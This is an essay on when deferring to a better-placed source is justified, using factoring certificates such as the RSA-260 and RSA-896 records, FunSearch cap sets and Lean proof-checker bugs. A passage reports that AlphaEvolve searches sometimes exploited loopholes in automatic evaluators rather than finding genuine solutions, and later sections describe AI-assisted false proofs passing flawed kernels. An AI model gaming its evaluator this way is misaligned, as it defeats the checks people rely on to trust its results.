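# Reasons You Can Check but Could Not Have Produced: Do They Solve the Problem of Deferring to a Superior Source?

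## The deference dilemma and the idea of a checkable reason

Deference is believing a claim because someone better placed to know has made it. Patients defer to doctors about drug doses, judges defer to forensic chemists, and most people who accept that the continents move have never looked at the measurements. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, mostly agree that nobody could live without deference, but they disagree about how it can be reasonable.

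The difficulty starts from two parties. A source offers a claim and perhaps a reason for it, and a recipient must decide whether to believe it. If the recipient can judge the reason, the source's word seems to add nothing to what the recipient could already establish, and the deference is idle. If the recipient cannot judge the reason, nothing seems to distinguish a good source from a confident bad one, and the deference is groundless. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

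1. A recipient either can assess the source's reason for a claim or cannot.
2. A recipient who can assess the reason could have reached the claim without the source.
3. A recipient who could have reached the claim without the source gains nothing by relying on it.
4. A recipient who cannot assess the reason has no adequate ground for thinking the source right.
5. So relying on a source is always either idle or groundless.

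The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks patients are right to listen to doctors has to reject one of them. Philosophers of expertise have mostly disputed premise 4, looking for indirect signs of reliability such as the track records that Alvin Goldman discussed in 2001. A less familiar response is to reject premise 2. There seem to be reasons that a person can verify from start to finish but would never have found, like a long proof or the factors of a very large number. If so, a person can be able to judge a reason and still need the source to provide it.

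### From Plato to the credentials problem

Plato's *Charmides*, a dialogue about temperance from the fourth century BC, already contains half of the dilemma. Critias proposes that temperance is a knowledge of knowledge, an ability to tell what oneself and other people know and do not know. Socrates tests the proposal by imagining a temperate man who has never studied medicine and wants to tell a real doctor from a quack. The man would have to judge whether the doctor's statements are true and his treatments right. But these concern health and disease, so only someone who knows medicine can judge them. Socrates concludes that only another doctor can test a doctor. He does not add the other half of the dilemma, that a doctor able to test another has no use for him.

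Michael Cholbi supplied that second half in 2007, in an argument about moral advice that he called the credentials problem. C. Thi Nguyen sets the argument out step by step in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. Cholbi grants that moral experts, meaning people who very reliably give correct moral advice, may exist and that other experts can recognise them. But the people who need the advice are non-experts, who cannot tell correct moral advice from incorrect. He thinks examining the adviser's reasoning as well would not help them, because a fake expert will offer bad moral reasons, and it takes moral expertise to tell bad reasons from good ones. Cholbi writes of recipients who can tell them apart, "Experts don't need the expertise of other experts."

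The same pattern appears outside ethics. In a 2015 book that Nguyen draws on, Elijah Millgram gives the example of an academic dean who has to approve a hire in an unfamiliar field and can only take the department's word. Alex Worsnip's encyclopedia entry, *Deference to Experts*, condenses Millgram's and Nguyen's point into a claim about track records. To know whether an expert has usually been right, one needs a way to check the expert's past claims without relying on the expert. Worsnip writes that anyone who has such a way is "in effect already an expert" and has "no (or at least, less) need" to defer.

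The words in Worsnip's brackets matter. The dilemma stands if a person who can check has no need to defer, but if that person merely has less need, some need remains. The remaining need may be tiny for the total on a restaurant bill and very large for a proof that took a specialist ten years. Worsnip is also writing about assessing a person's record, whereas premise 2 concerns the reason for one particular claim. A recipient may be able to judge that reason without knowing anything about the source's record.

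Nguyen rejects Cholbi's conclusion, arguing that Cholbi treats non-experts as complete novices. Most people who ask for advice are somewhere between novice and expert. Two of Nguyen's cases bear directly on the premises. In Faster, a teacher has to decide at once whether to report a student for plagiarism. The teacher and a friend, Samantha, nearly always agree in the end, but Samantha needs only moments to reach conclusions that take the teacher a month, so the teacher defers to her. The teacher could have reached the same view alone and still gains something by relying on her, which counts against premise 3. In Challenger, an academic adviser keeps producing arguments that the narrator, on reflection, recognises as better than the grounds he had been relying on. The narrator judges each argument for himself, though he had not thought of any of them.

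Nguyen designed Challenger to show how one expert can rate another above himself. It also comes close to being a counterexample to premise 2, but it falls short in two ways. First, the narrator did not come up with the arguments, but that does not show that he could not have. Second, he judges which arguments are better only by his own sense that they are, and that sense may be faulty. Arithmetic offers a case that avoids both problems.

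### Finding a factor and confirming one

Someone checking by hand whether 8,051 is prime would try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on up through the primes, and would first succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Someone who is given the factors 83 and 97 needs only one multiplication to see that 8,051 is not prime, since 83 × 97 = 8,300 − 249 = 8,051. After doing it, the recipient knows this as well as anybody does.

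The gap between finding the factors and checking them is only one of effort here, perhaps twenty minutes against twenty seconds, and it varies from reader to reader. A reader who knows some algebra may notice that 8,051 is 8,100 minus 49, or 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and so find the factors as quickly as they could check them.

Whether a reason is checkable or producible therefore depends on the person receiving it. A reason is checkable for a recipient who can tell whether it establishes the claim, and producible for a recipient who could have found it, in each case using the time, tools and training they have. The teacher in Faster was short of time, and the person who fails to see the difference of two squares is short of training.

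Without that restriction, premise 2 would hold in a case like this one. Anyone who can test a proposed factor could, given unlimited time, find one unaided by testing every candidate. For 8,051, that takes about half an hour. For a 260-digit number with two prime factors of 130 digits each, there are about 3 × 10^127 primes of the right length to try. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^109 seconds, while the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Far better methods exist, but they too are out of reach for almost everyone. Without the restriction, then, "could have reached the claim without the source" is true only in a sense that has no bearing on what someone with limited time should believe.

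RSA is an encryption scheme whose security rests on the difficulty of factoring. In 1991 its inventors' company published a list of challenge numbers, each the product of two large secret primes. The largest one factored before 2026 was RSA-250, in 2020, after months of work on tens of thousands of computers. On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced a factor of the 260-digit RSA-260 by posting on X a string of 130 digits followed by the words "divides RSA-260". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out that confirming this took one division.

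Nobody outside Cognition knew at that point how Lu had done it. Lu mentioned pencil and paper, probably as a joke, and Scientific American guessed at random sampling of primes, which the numbers above rule out. Six days later Lu published a technical account, which Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarised. Lu had used the general number field sieve, a factoring method that experts already knew well, in heavily optimised software running on graphics processors. The job took about 4,900 processor-days, or some 350 processors working for a fortnight, and Lu put the equivalent cost at around $414,000. Cognition's AI coding agents, called Devin, helped to write and speed up the code, tune its settings and organise the computation. None of this affected whether the 130 digits divided RSA-260, so even people who had the method wrong or suspected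 a stunt could check that on the first day.

The second case followed within weeks. Stephen Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reported factoring that number with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September, and gave the number and its two 135-digit factors. RSA-260 is named for its 260 decimal digits, while RSA-896 is named for its 896 binary digits, which make 270 decimal digits. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Weis is a researcher at Anthropic and ran the work on idle graphics processors.

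A company with several hundred graphics processors and the engineers to run them can produce the factors of RSA-260, while nearly everyone else can only check them. The gap in effort between producing and checking widens quickly as the numbers grow. *New RSA number factored*, a blog post from the day of Lu's announcement, estimates that breaking a key of 2,048 binary digits, the smallest size that experts now recommend, would take roughly ten billion times the effort of factoring RSA-260. Checking the result by multiplying the two factors with the schoolbook method would take about six times the work it takes for RSA-260.

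These examples also show that outsiders can check some results in a subject but not others, whereas older discussions can leave the impression that whole subjects are either open or closed to them. Nguyen remarks that a good proof in number theory looks the same to him as mechanically generated garbage. Yet he could confirm Lu's factor, which is also a result about numbers.

### Certificates, and what makes a check good

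Computer scientists call things like Lu's 130 digits certificates. A certificate is an object, such as a proof or a pair of factors, that lets a recipient confirm a claim by a procedure. The procedure must be fixed in advance so that the outcome does not depend on how persuasive the source is.

The first is soundness, which means that false claims fail the check, always or with a stated high probability, whatever the source does. A quick test of the last three digits of Weis's factors lacks this property. One factor ends in 919 and the other in 489. Since 919 × 489 = 449,391, their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. This test would catch a typing error in the final digits, but any two numbers with those endings would pass, so a fraud could invent the other 132 digits of each. Multiplying the factors in full is a sound check. If the product matches, the claim is true, whether the person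 who supplied the factors is honest, lucky or hostile. The escape therefore looks promising against the charge of groundlessness, because the recipient's confidence no longer rests on the source's character or record.

A check is complete if it accepts every true claim that is properly supported. A pocket calculator that overflows at ten digits is incomplete because it will never accept the correct factors of RSA-896. A check that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Because completeness covers only properly supported claims, a failed check does not show that the claim is false. If someone offers 79 and 103 as factors of 8,051, the check fails because their product is 8,137, but that does not make 8,051 any more likely to be prime.

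Even a sound and complete check confirms only the claim being checked. Multiplying Weis's factors together shows that they are factors of RSA-896, but not that Claude helped to find them or that anyone's bank account is in danger.

### Four combinations

A reason can be checkable, producible, both, or neither, since the two properties are separate. Each case has everyday examples, several of them similar to Nguyen's.

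| Can the recipient check it? | Could the recipient have produced it? | Example | What becomes of deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An accountant's total, for a client who knows the algebra and has a free evening | Idle, apart from the time it saves |
| Yes | No | A mechanic's repair, for a driver who could never have found the fault but can turn the key | The disputed case: premise 2 fails |
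| No | Yes | One's own argument for a belief one is attached to | A second opinion would help, but the ground for trusting it must come from elsewhere |
| No | No | A critic's verdict on a free-jazz record, for a newcomer to the music | Groundless, unless there is indirect evidence that the critic is reliable |

Checking a reason is not simply an easier version of finding one, because people can find a reason without being able to check it. Nguyen suggests that most people have "blurry spots" about the quality of their own philosophical arguments, especially when the conclusion matters to them, and that they rely on friends and critics to point out what they have missed.

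The jazz critic represents the hardest cases, which include fields where only experts can tell who is an expert. Nguyen calls these fields cognitive islands, and Cholbi places moral advice among them.

The driver's position relative to the mechanic is the one that matters for escaping the dilemma, but the driver's test is rough. If the engine starts, that is good evidence that the car is fixed but weaker evidence that the mechanic named the right fault, because a car may start for other reasons. Someone given the factors of RSA-260 is in the same position but has a conclusive test, which is to multiply the factors and compare the result with the original number.

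Defenders of the escape hold that in such cases the recipient has gained, on good grounds, a truth that was out of reach, so relying on the source was neither idle nor groundless. Some critics reply that the recipient has only shifted their trust. Nobody multiplies two 130-digit numbers by hand, so the person who "checks" Lu's result is trusting a computer, the people who programmed it, and their own grasp of what the output means. Other critics accept that the check succeeds but argue that the recipient has then learned something from Lu without deferring to him. Once the division comes out even, they say, the recipient believes the result because of the arithmetic and no longer relies on Lu's word.

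## The case that checking escapes the dilemma

Defenders of the escape answer the charge of idleness first and the charge of groundlessness second. Their argument has six steps:

1. A source offers a claim together with a reason for it.
2. With the time, tools and training they have, the recipient could not have found this reason or any other adequate reason for the claim.
3. So the source has provided something the recipient could not have got alone, and relying on the source is not idle.
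4. The recipient has a check that false claims almost never pass, whoever supplies the reason.
5. The recipient runs the check, and the reason passes.
6. So the recipient has a ground for the claim that does not depend on the source's honesty or skill, and relying on the source is not groundless.

The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 4. Step 2 includes the words "or any other adequate reason" because there is often more than one way to establish a claim. A computer can show in well under a second that a 260-digit number is not prime, without finding any of its factors. Eric Lu's 130-digit factor was therefore unnecessary for someone who only wanted to know whether RSA-260 was prime, but not for someone who wanted to know what divides it.

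### Goldman on recognising and producing

The philosophical groundwork for step 4 comes from Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which addresses the different problem of how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman is partly answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's reliance on experts necessarily blind. He considers five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these.

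They face an objection close to Worsnip's, that a novice seems to have no way of telling whether the expert's past answers were right. Goldman replies by distinguishing esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot determine, from exoteric ones, whose truth a novice can. He argues that a statement is esoteric or exoteric only relative to a position. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun on 22 April 2130 in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but ordinary people in Santa Fe on that day will be able to check by looking up, without having learned any astronomy.

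Goldman's other example is broken systems. When a car, an air conditioner or a living body goes wrong, untrained people usually cannot name a treatment that would fix it. They can, however, watch someone apply a treatment and see the system recover, and Goldman adds that it should recover faster than untreated systems do. In a footnote he says that people with real expertise in repair can produce a correct treatment when asked, as well as recognise one that somebody else proposes. The expert can therefore both produce and check a reason, while the novice can only check one, and only after the treatment has worked.

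Goldman then argues that if someone repeatedly makes statements that are esoteric at the time and turn out to be right, novices can conclude that this person has some special way of knowing, presumably a store of information and a method for using it. They need not know what the method is. He rules out lucky guessing by pointing to the number of possible answers. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who planned the moon landing chose among indefinitely many sequences of steps. Suppose that exactly one of 10,000 medicines would cure each of two ailments. Someone guessing at random would get both right once in 100 million attempts, but would guess two coin tosses correctly once in four. A record of yes-or-no answers therefore has to be much longer to provide equally strong evidence, and even a long one has statistical limits.

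Novices who have verified a few experts in this way have some reason to trust the people those experts train or vouch for. But Goldman, who describes his conclusion as "a cause for neither elation nor gloom," admits that a novice will only occasionally have access to an expert's record. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to research the past successes of two rival witnesses.

The inference from track records supports a weaker conclusion than the escape requires. People in 2130 will be able to check the eclipse prediction by looking up, but by then they won't need the prediction, and their check couldn't help someone in 2000 decide whether to believe it. A verified prediction gives the novice a reason to believe the astronomer's next one, which the novice still cannot check. That belief depends on the astronomer's skill, so it does not satisfy step 6. Lu's factor was different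 because anyone with a computer could test it as soon as he posted it, without drawing any conclusion about Lu.

Goldman's paper describes this situation better elsewhere, where it distinguishes direct from indirect argumentative justification. In the direct kind, a hearer becomes justified in believing an argument's premises and in thinking that they support its conclusion. In the indirect kind, the hearer notices that one expert answers every objection while a rival leaves some unanswered, and infers that the first expert probably knows more. Goldman thinks novices will rarely get the direct kind from rival experts, because many of the premises are esoteric and novices are badly placed to judge how well they support the conclusion. That seems right about most expert arguments, but a certificate is an exception because it leaves the recipient with no esoteric premises to judge. The factors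 of 8,051, for example, come with one premise, that 83 × 97 = 8,051, which the recipient can confirm.

### The cap set of size 512

The best-known early case of an AI system supplying such a reason for an open problem concerns cap sets. There are 3^8, or 6,561, lists of eight entries in which every entry is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in each of the eight positions, their entries are either all the same or all different. (Equivalently, the entries in each position add up to a multiple of three.) A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one for each length of list. The card game Set uses the four-entry version, where the largest cap set has 20 of the 81 cards.

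Checking a proposed cap set is simple because any two lists determine the third list on their line. Where the two have the same entry, the third has that entry too, and where they differ, it has the remaining one. The checker works out the third list for each pair and checks that it is not in the collection. For example, if the lists have two entries instead of eight, 00, 01, 10 and 11 make six pairs, and the third lists are 02, 20, 22, 22, 21 and 12. All of these contain a 2 and none of the original four does, so the four lists form a cap set.

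A collection of 512 lists has 130,816 pairs. A laptop can test them in about a second, while a person taking ten seconds over each would need around 363 hours, or nine working weeks. If every pair passes, the test shows that a cap set of size 512 exists, but it doesn't rule out a larger one.

Finding such a collection is much harder. Before 2023, the largest known cap set for eight entries had 496 lists. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues put the number of possibilities at around 3^1600, far too many to try. Their system, FunSearch, paired a language model with an automatic evaluator. The model wrote short programs that gave each of the 6,561 lists a priority. A fixed program then went through the lists in order of priority and added each one unless it would complete a line. The evaluator scored each result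 by its size and gave no score to anything that was not a cap set. FunSearch put high-scoring programs back into the model's prompt to help it write new ones, and after about a million samples the researchers had a cap set of 512 lists.

Google DeepMind (2023), which developed the system, announced this in December of that year as the first time a large language model had been used to make a discovery on a challenging open problem in science or mathematics. AI systems have since solved far harder problems, but this result is still useful here because the whole check can be described in a paragraph.

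Checking also separates a source's reliability from the value of what it supplies. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) reports that only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that the model used much information about the problem, and describe it as a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas. Applying Goldman's inference to that record gives little reason to expect the next run to beat 496. Neither the low success rate nor those doubts weaken the case for the lists that reached 512, because each list can be checked directly.

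In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) call a computation mathematically transparent if people understand it well enough to say, at any stage, which piece of reasoning it is carrying out. Language models are not transparent in this sense, so Duede and Davey think their bare assertions can give at most inductive support, the sort that comes from a good track record. They compare this to Tyler Burge's example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has been right often enough, we have some reason to believe the next theorem, but Duede and Davey deny that this gives us mathematical knowledge of it.

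They think we know that a cap set of size 512 exists, because human mathematicians verified it. They class this as a priori knowledge, which rests on reasoning rather than observation. In their view, the knowledge comes from the check and not directly from the model's output, and they argue that a transparent proof-checking program could do the same for proofs too long for anyone to read.

Duede and Davey do not describe how the mathematicians did this, but the supplement shows that they used the program as well as the collection it had generated. They noticed that the first 128 lists in the collection contained no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero entries, and the last 128 had five. By comparing these groups with the program, they worked out rules for membership and rebuilt the collection as four sets of 128.

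It is less clear that mathematicians could not have found the set themselves. They had not beaten 496, but as Nguyen's Challenger case showed, people can fail to think of something they could have thought of. *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) describes a short construction that turns certain cap sets into larger ones. Applied to a 112-element cap set known since the 1970s, it gives a set of 4 × (112 + 16) = 512 elements. This is the FunSearch cap set in different coordinates, so a specialist with the right idea could have written it down decades ago.

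Holden had the FunSearch set to compare with, and had help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with exploration, code and the manuscript. So step 2 has to mean that the recipient could not have produced the reason with the ideas, time and equipment they had. This is a weaker sense of "could not" than the one that applies to a person trying to factor RSA-260 on a laptop. It still seems enough for step 3, since a mathematician in 2023 who lacked the idea could not tell how long it would take to find. For eight entries, 512 was still the record in November 2026. Holden's paper sets new records of 1,104 for nine entries and 5,744 for eleven, with proofs and exact checks of the pairs, about 16.5 million in the larger set.

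### What a passed check does to belief

How much a recipient should believe after a pass depends mainly on how often false claims pass. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the check, c the rate at which true claims pass, and f the rate at which false claims pass. Bayes's rule gives the probability after a pass as

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the claim is surprising, with p at 1%, and the check passes every true claim, so c is 1. Out of a million such claims, 10,000 are true and 990,000 are false. If the false-pass rate is one in a million, about one false claim passes along with the 10,000 true ones, and a claim that passes has about a 99.99% probability of being true. If the rate is 20%, 198,000 false claims pass, and the probability falls to just under 5% (10,000 out of 208,000).

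| False-pass rate | False claims that pass, out of 990,000 | Probability that a passed claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 5 | 198,000 | 4.8% |

Completeness matters much less once a claim has passed. If the strictest check in the table wrongly rejected half of all true claims, the recipient would still be about 99.98% sure of a claim that passed. The starting probability matters a great deal, because a claim with a one-in-a-million chance of being true would reach about 50% after passing that same check.

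The bottom row covers many everyday tests. Suppose a car with a fault still starts on one cold morning in five, and its owner buys a fuel additive that they think has a 1% chance of curing the fault. The owner pours it in and the car starts the next morning. That should raise the owner's confidence only to about 5%. Goldman's requirement that a treated system recover faster than untreated ones guards against reading too much into such a result.

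The false-pass rate must also reflect how often false claims pass with the support a source would actually offer, because a source who wants to be believed will not choose that support at random. If the seller picks a mild day for the demonstration, when the car would start nine times in ten even if the seller's claim about it were false, then the relevant rate is 90% and a successful start is almost no evidence for the claim.

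The two rates can differ enormously. One test described earlier checked only the last three digits of RSA-896's proposed factors, whose product has to end in 391. A large prime can have any of 400 three-digit endings, and for each ending of one factor, exactly one ending of the other gives 391. Two large primes picked at random would therefore pass about once in 400 attempts. A pass at that rate would raise the recipient's confidence from 1% to 80%. But anyone who knows the test can choose endings that fit. The false-pass rate against such a person is 100%, so a pass leaves the recipient's confidence at 1%.

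Computer scientists build this requirement into their definitions. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier by answering its questions. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) defines such a system as sound if no cheating prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with a small probability. This definition covers every strategy a prover might use, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

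Not everything called verification offers a guarantee this strong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sorts earlier work by whether it limits false acceptance for every prover strategy or only limits the average error over a range of tasks. One method it describes, Self-Proving Models, requires soundness against every prover but measures the model's success at convincing the verifier as an average over inputs. The different treatment makes sense because a source that sometimes fails to support a true claim leaves the recipient without that truth, while a loophole in the check can be used repeatedly to pass off falsehoods.

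This matters even when no one is dishonest. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes experiments with AlphaEvolve, a later system that also combines language models with automatic evaluators. The search sometimes found loopholes in the evaluator instead of genuine solutions. One cause was that the evaluator tested a condition only at separate points when it should hold everywhere. If a function must be positive, for example, the search will keep one that dips below zero between those points if it scores higher.

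More attempts make the problem worse. If each of a million false candidates has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, there is about a 63% chance that at least one passes, and the recipient will see that one. The FunSearch evaluator avoided this because it tested the defining property of a cap set exactly, so a collection containing a line could not pass however many programs the model wrote. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) makes the general point that once the checker is correct, the proposals can come from anything, including random tinkering. In its account, mathematicians still have to design tests that reflect the mathematics they care about and supply the arguments that lead from particular constructions to general theorems.

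### What the argument needs

The six steps hold for Lu's factor, and they hold for the cap set if "could not have found" includes not having the idea. Whether they hold more widely depends on the answers to these questions:

- How often is a reason out of the recipient's reach to find but within their reach to check, and did the recipient really have no other route to the claim?
- Who or what carries out the check, and does the recipient have better grounds for trusting that than for trusting the source?
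- Does the false-pass rate still hold when a person or a search has selected the support because it passes, and how low can the rate be if the recipient checks only part of the reason?
- Is the statement that passed the check the same as the claim that the recipient wants to believe?
- What can a recipient do in subjects that have no sound test? *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) grants that a reliable evaluator gives strong grounds for belief, but notes that this route is open only in fields that have evaluators, such as algorithms, proofs and code.
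- Once the reason has passed, is the recipient still relying on the source at all?

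## The case that checking only moves the trust elsewhere

Critics can accept that a recipient who checks a reason no longer depends on the source's honesty or skill, and still object that the recipient now depends on other things. Testing Lu's factor requires trusting a computer and its programmers. Even someone who multiplies 83 by 97 by hand relies on remembering the times tables and copying the digits correctly. Nobody checks all of these things, and any check would rely on something further. On this view, the recipient has exchanged one unexamined authority for another, so the charge of groundlessness still applies.

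### Hume's accumulating doubt

David Hume gave a version of this argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He grants that the rules of arithmetic are certain but argues that people make mistakes in applying them, so even a demonstration yields only a probability. He observes that no mathematician fully trusts a new proof on first finding it. The mathematician's confidence rises with each recheck, rises further when friends approve of the proof, and is greatest when scholars everywhere approve of it.

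A small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over a long proof. Suppose a careful person gets one step in 1,000 wrong, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that a proof of n steps contains no mistake is then 0.999 to the power n, which is 93% for 70 steps, 49.6% for 700, and less than 0.1% for 7,000.

The usual reply is that proofs have redundant support. If a second reader independently catches nine mistakes in ten, the rate of surviving mistakes falls to one in 10,000 steps, and a 700-step proof has a 93% chance of being free of mistakes. A third such reader raises that to 99.3%. Mathematicians also test general claims on small cases, look for a second route to the same result, and build on theorems in ways that would expose a false one. Hume knew about redundancy, and mentions that merchants arrange their accounts to guard against the bookkeeper's mistakes.

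A theorem is also often true even when a step in its proof is wrong. In 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked for a machine check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he still had small doubts about it. According to slides from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team checked the proof and made only minor corrections.

Hume also argued that a person's estimate of their own error rate is a judgement that may be wrong, so it needs a correction, and that correction needs another. He thought each correction must weaken the original belief until nothing was left of it. That does not follow, because the estimate may have been too pessimistic. Suppose the careful person thinks it equally likely that they get one step in 500 wrong or none at all. Their expected error rate is still one in 1,000. But the chance that their 700-step proof has no errors is now the average of 24.6%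 and 100%, or about 62%, which is higher than before the extra doubt.

The redundancy reply raises a problem for defenders of the escape, since the extra readers are usually other people, whom the recipient has to trust. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts how twelve referees spent four years on a proof, announced by Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson in 1998, that nobody can stack spheres more tightly than a greengrocer stacks oranges. The referees said they were 99% certain it was correct. Everyone else then had to rely on referees who could not remove their own remaining doubt. Hales started a project in 2003 to have a machine check the proof and finished it in 2014.

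### The four-color theorem

Philosophers had been arguing about the use of computers in proofs since the 1970s. The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977. They argued that a smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. A computer took more than a month to show that no such map could contain any of them. When Duede and Davey discussed the case in 2024, nobody had found a proof that people could check without a computer.

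In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that belief in the four-color theorem depends on an extra premise, that carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims. Nobody can establish this premise about equipment by pure reasoning. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians do know the theorem, but know it empirically, from something like an experiment. In 1980 Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker went further, arguing that mathematics had always been empirical in some sense, which would mean that Appel and Haken's proof had changed nothing of philosophical importance.

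Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's conclusion in 1998, using a comparison with memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may remember having proved an intermediate result that morning and carry on. Tymoczko's reasoning seems to imply that this is an experiment too, with the mathematician's brain as the equipment. Burge disagrees, because he thinks the mathematician infers the theorem from the remembered reasoning, without adding a premise about how good their memory is. Duede and Davey point out that if such a premise were needed, mathematical papers would be full of claims about memory. Burge calls memory a resource for reasoning, and holds that people are entitled to believe what such a resource gives them unless they have grounds for doubt.

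He treats Appel and Haken's program the same way, because it carried out the steps they would have taken themselves and they understood what it was doing at each point. Appel and Haken had tested the program first, but Duede and Davey, who side with Burge, reply that the tests show only that the machine is fit to do the reasoning, and that the reasoning itself is the ground for believing the theorem.

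Tymoczko and Burge disagree about what kind of ground the recipient has for trust, but both think there is one. The trust would be groundless only if there were none, and Tymoczko's premise about computers does not show this, since an empirical reason to trust a program is still a reason. Burge requires less of the recipient, who need not collect evidence of reliability in advance but loses the ground for trust as soon as somebody finds a reason to doubt.

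### An opaque source with a transparent checker

Nobody can follow what a language model does as Appel and Haken followed their program, but Duede and Davey think that a proof-checking program can make up for this. Suppose that a model produces an enormous proof and its users have it set out the proof as a tree of statements. The tree would be too long for anyone to read, but a person can write a program to confirm that it starts from genuine axioms and that every later statement follows by a standard rule. Someone who understands the checking program could in principle say at any moment what it is doing, for example that it is on inference 15,435 and is checking a use of modus ponens, the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q".

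Duede and Davey think that if the program finds no errors, its users know a priori that a correct proof exists, and so that the theorem is true. A neural network that had never misjudged a map and classified all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's cases correctly would still give its users only inductive grounds for believing the theorem.

The argument depends on what "transparent" means. Duede and Davey take their account from Kathleen Creel, who distinguishes two kinds of transparency. The first requires that people know and understand the procedure a program follows, and the second requires that they can see how the code carries it out. Duede and Davey imagine a checker that has both kinds. Whether real checkers do depends partly on how people built them.

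### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Most AI mathematics uses Lean, which began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying other software. Lean has two main parts. A large elaborator translates what the user types, including shortcuts and calls to automatic search, into a minimal language with no shortcuts. A small kernel only checks expressions in that minimal language.

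To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", a user can type a short command that searches for a proof. The elaborator turns the result into an explicit expression that takes a proof h of "A and B" and pairs its second half with its first, in that order. The kernel then works out what the expression proves. The second half of h proves B and the first half proves A, so the pair proves "B and A", which matches the claim. If the expression had kept the halves in their original order, it would have proved "A and B" instead, and the kernel would have rejected it because it did not match the claim.

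Computer scientists call the principle behind this design the De Bruijn criterion. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text, sums it up as "the tactic engine proposes; the kernel disposes" (tactics are the programs that search for proofs). The elaborator, the tactics and an AI that writes the input may all be faulty, or even hostile, but if the kernel is correct and runs as intended, the worst they can do is produce an expression that it rejects. The finished expression is a certificate, like Lu's 130 digits, though it can be millions of times longer.

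Hume's arithmetic works differently for a program. If a kernel has a bug, it will make the same mistake every time the same case comes up, rather than a random slip once in every thousand steps, so running it again adds very little. A second checker written by different programmers, preferably in a different programming language, is more useful. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives this as the answer to the worry that one computer is just checking another's work, since a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another.

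### False proofs that passed

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel wrongly accepted the disproof, and so did a recent version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey had written in the language Rust.

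The disproof was wrong. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes an account from Lean's developers, who found two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in Nanoda. When a user defined certain nested kinds of object, the kernel did not check one argument. An ill-formed expression there was enough to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. Nanoda did check that argument, but the proof used an expression that Nanoda's own bug let through. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its code for such definitions is a port of the kernel's.

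A fix for the bug in Bailey's program had come out a week before the report about the kernel. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

A notice of 22 July from Lean (2026) describes another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running alongside the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. Later release notes from Lean list further fixes. Some were for bugs that also affected the recommended way of checking an untrusted proof, unless the user also ran an external checker. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in Isabelle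 and many other proof assistants.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) described a failure outside the kernel. Lean allows a proof to trust the result of running compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation. For one text-handling function, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers when asked for a slice at an extremely distant position. The security firm's researchers used this disagreement to derive a contradiction, and from that a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. Anyone could detect the trick by asking Lean for the proof's axioms, because the list contained the three standard ones and a fourth recording that the proof relied on the compiler.

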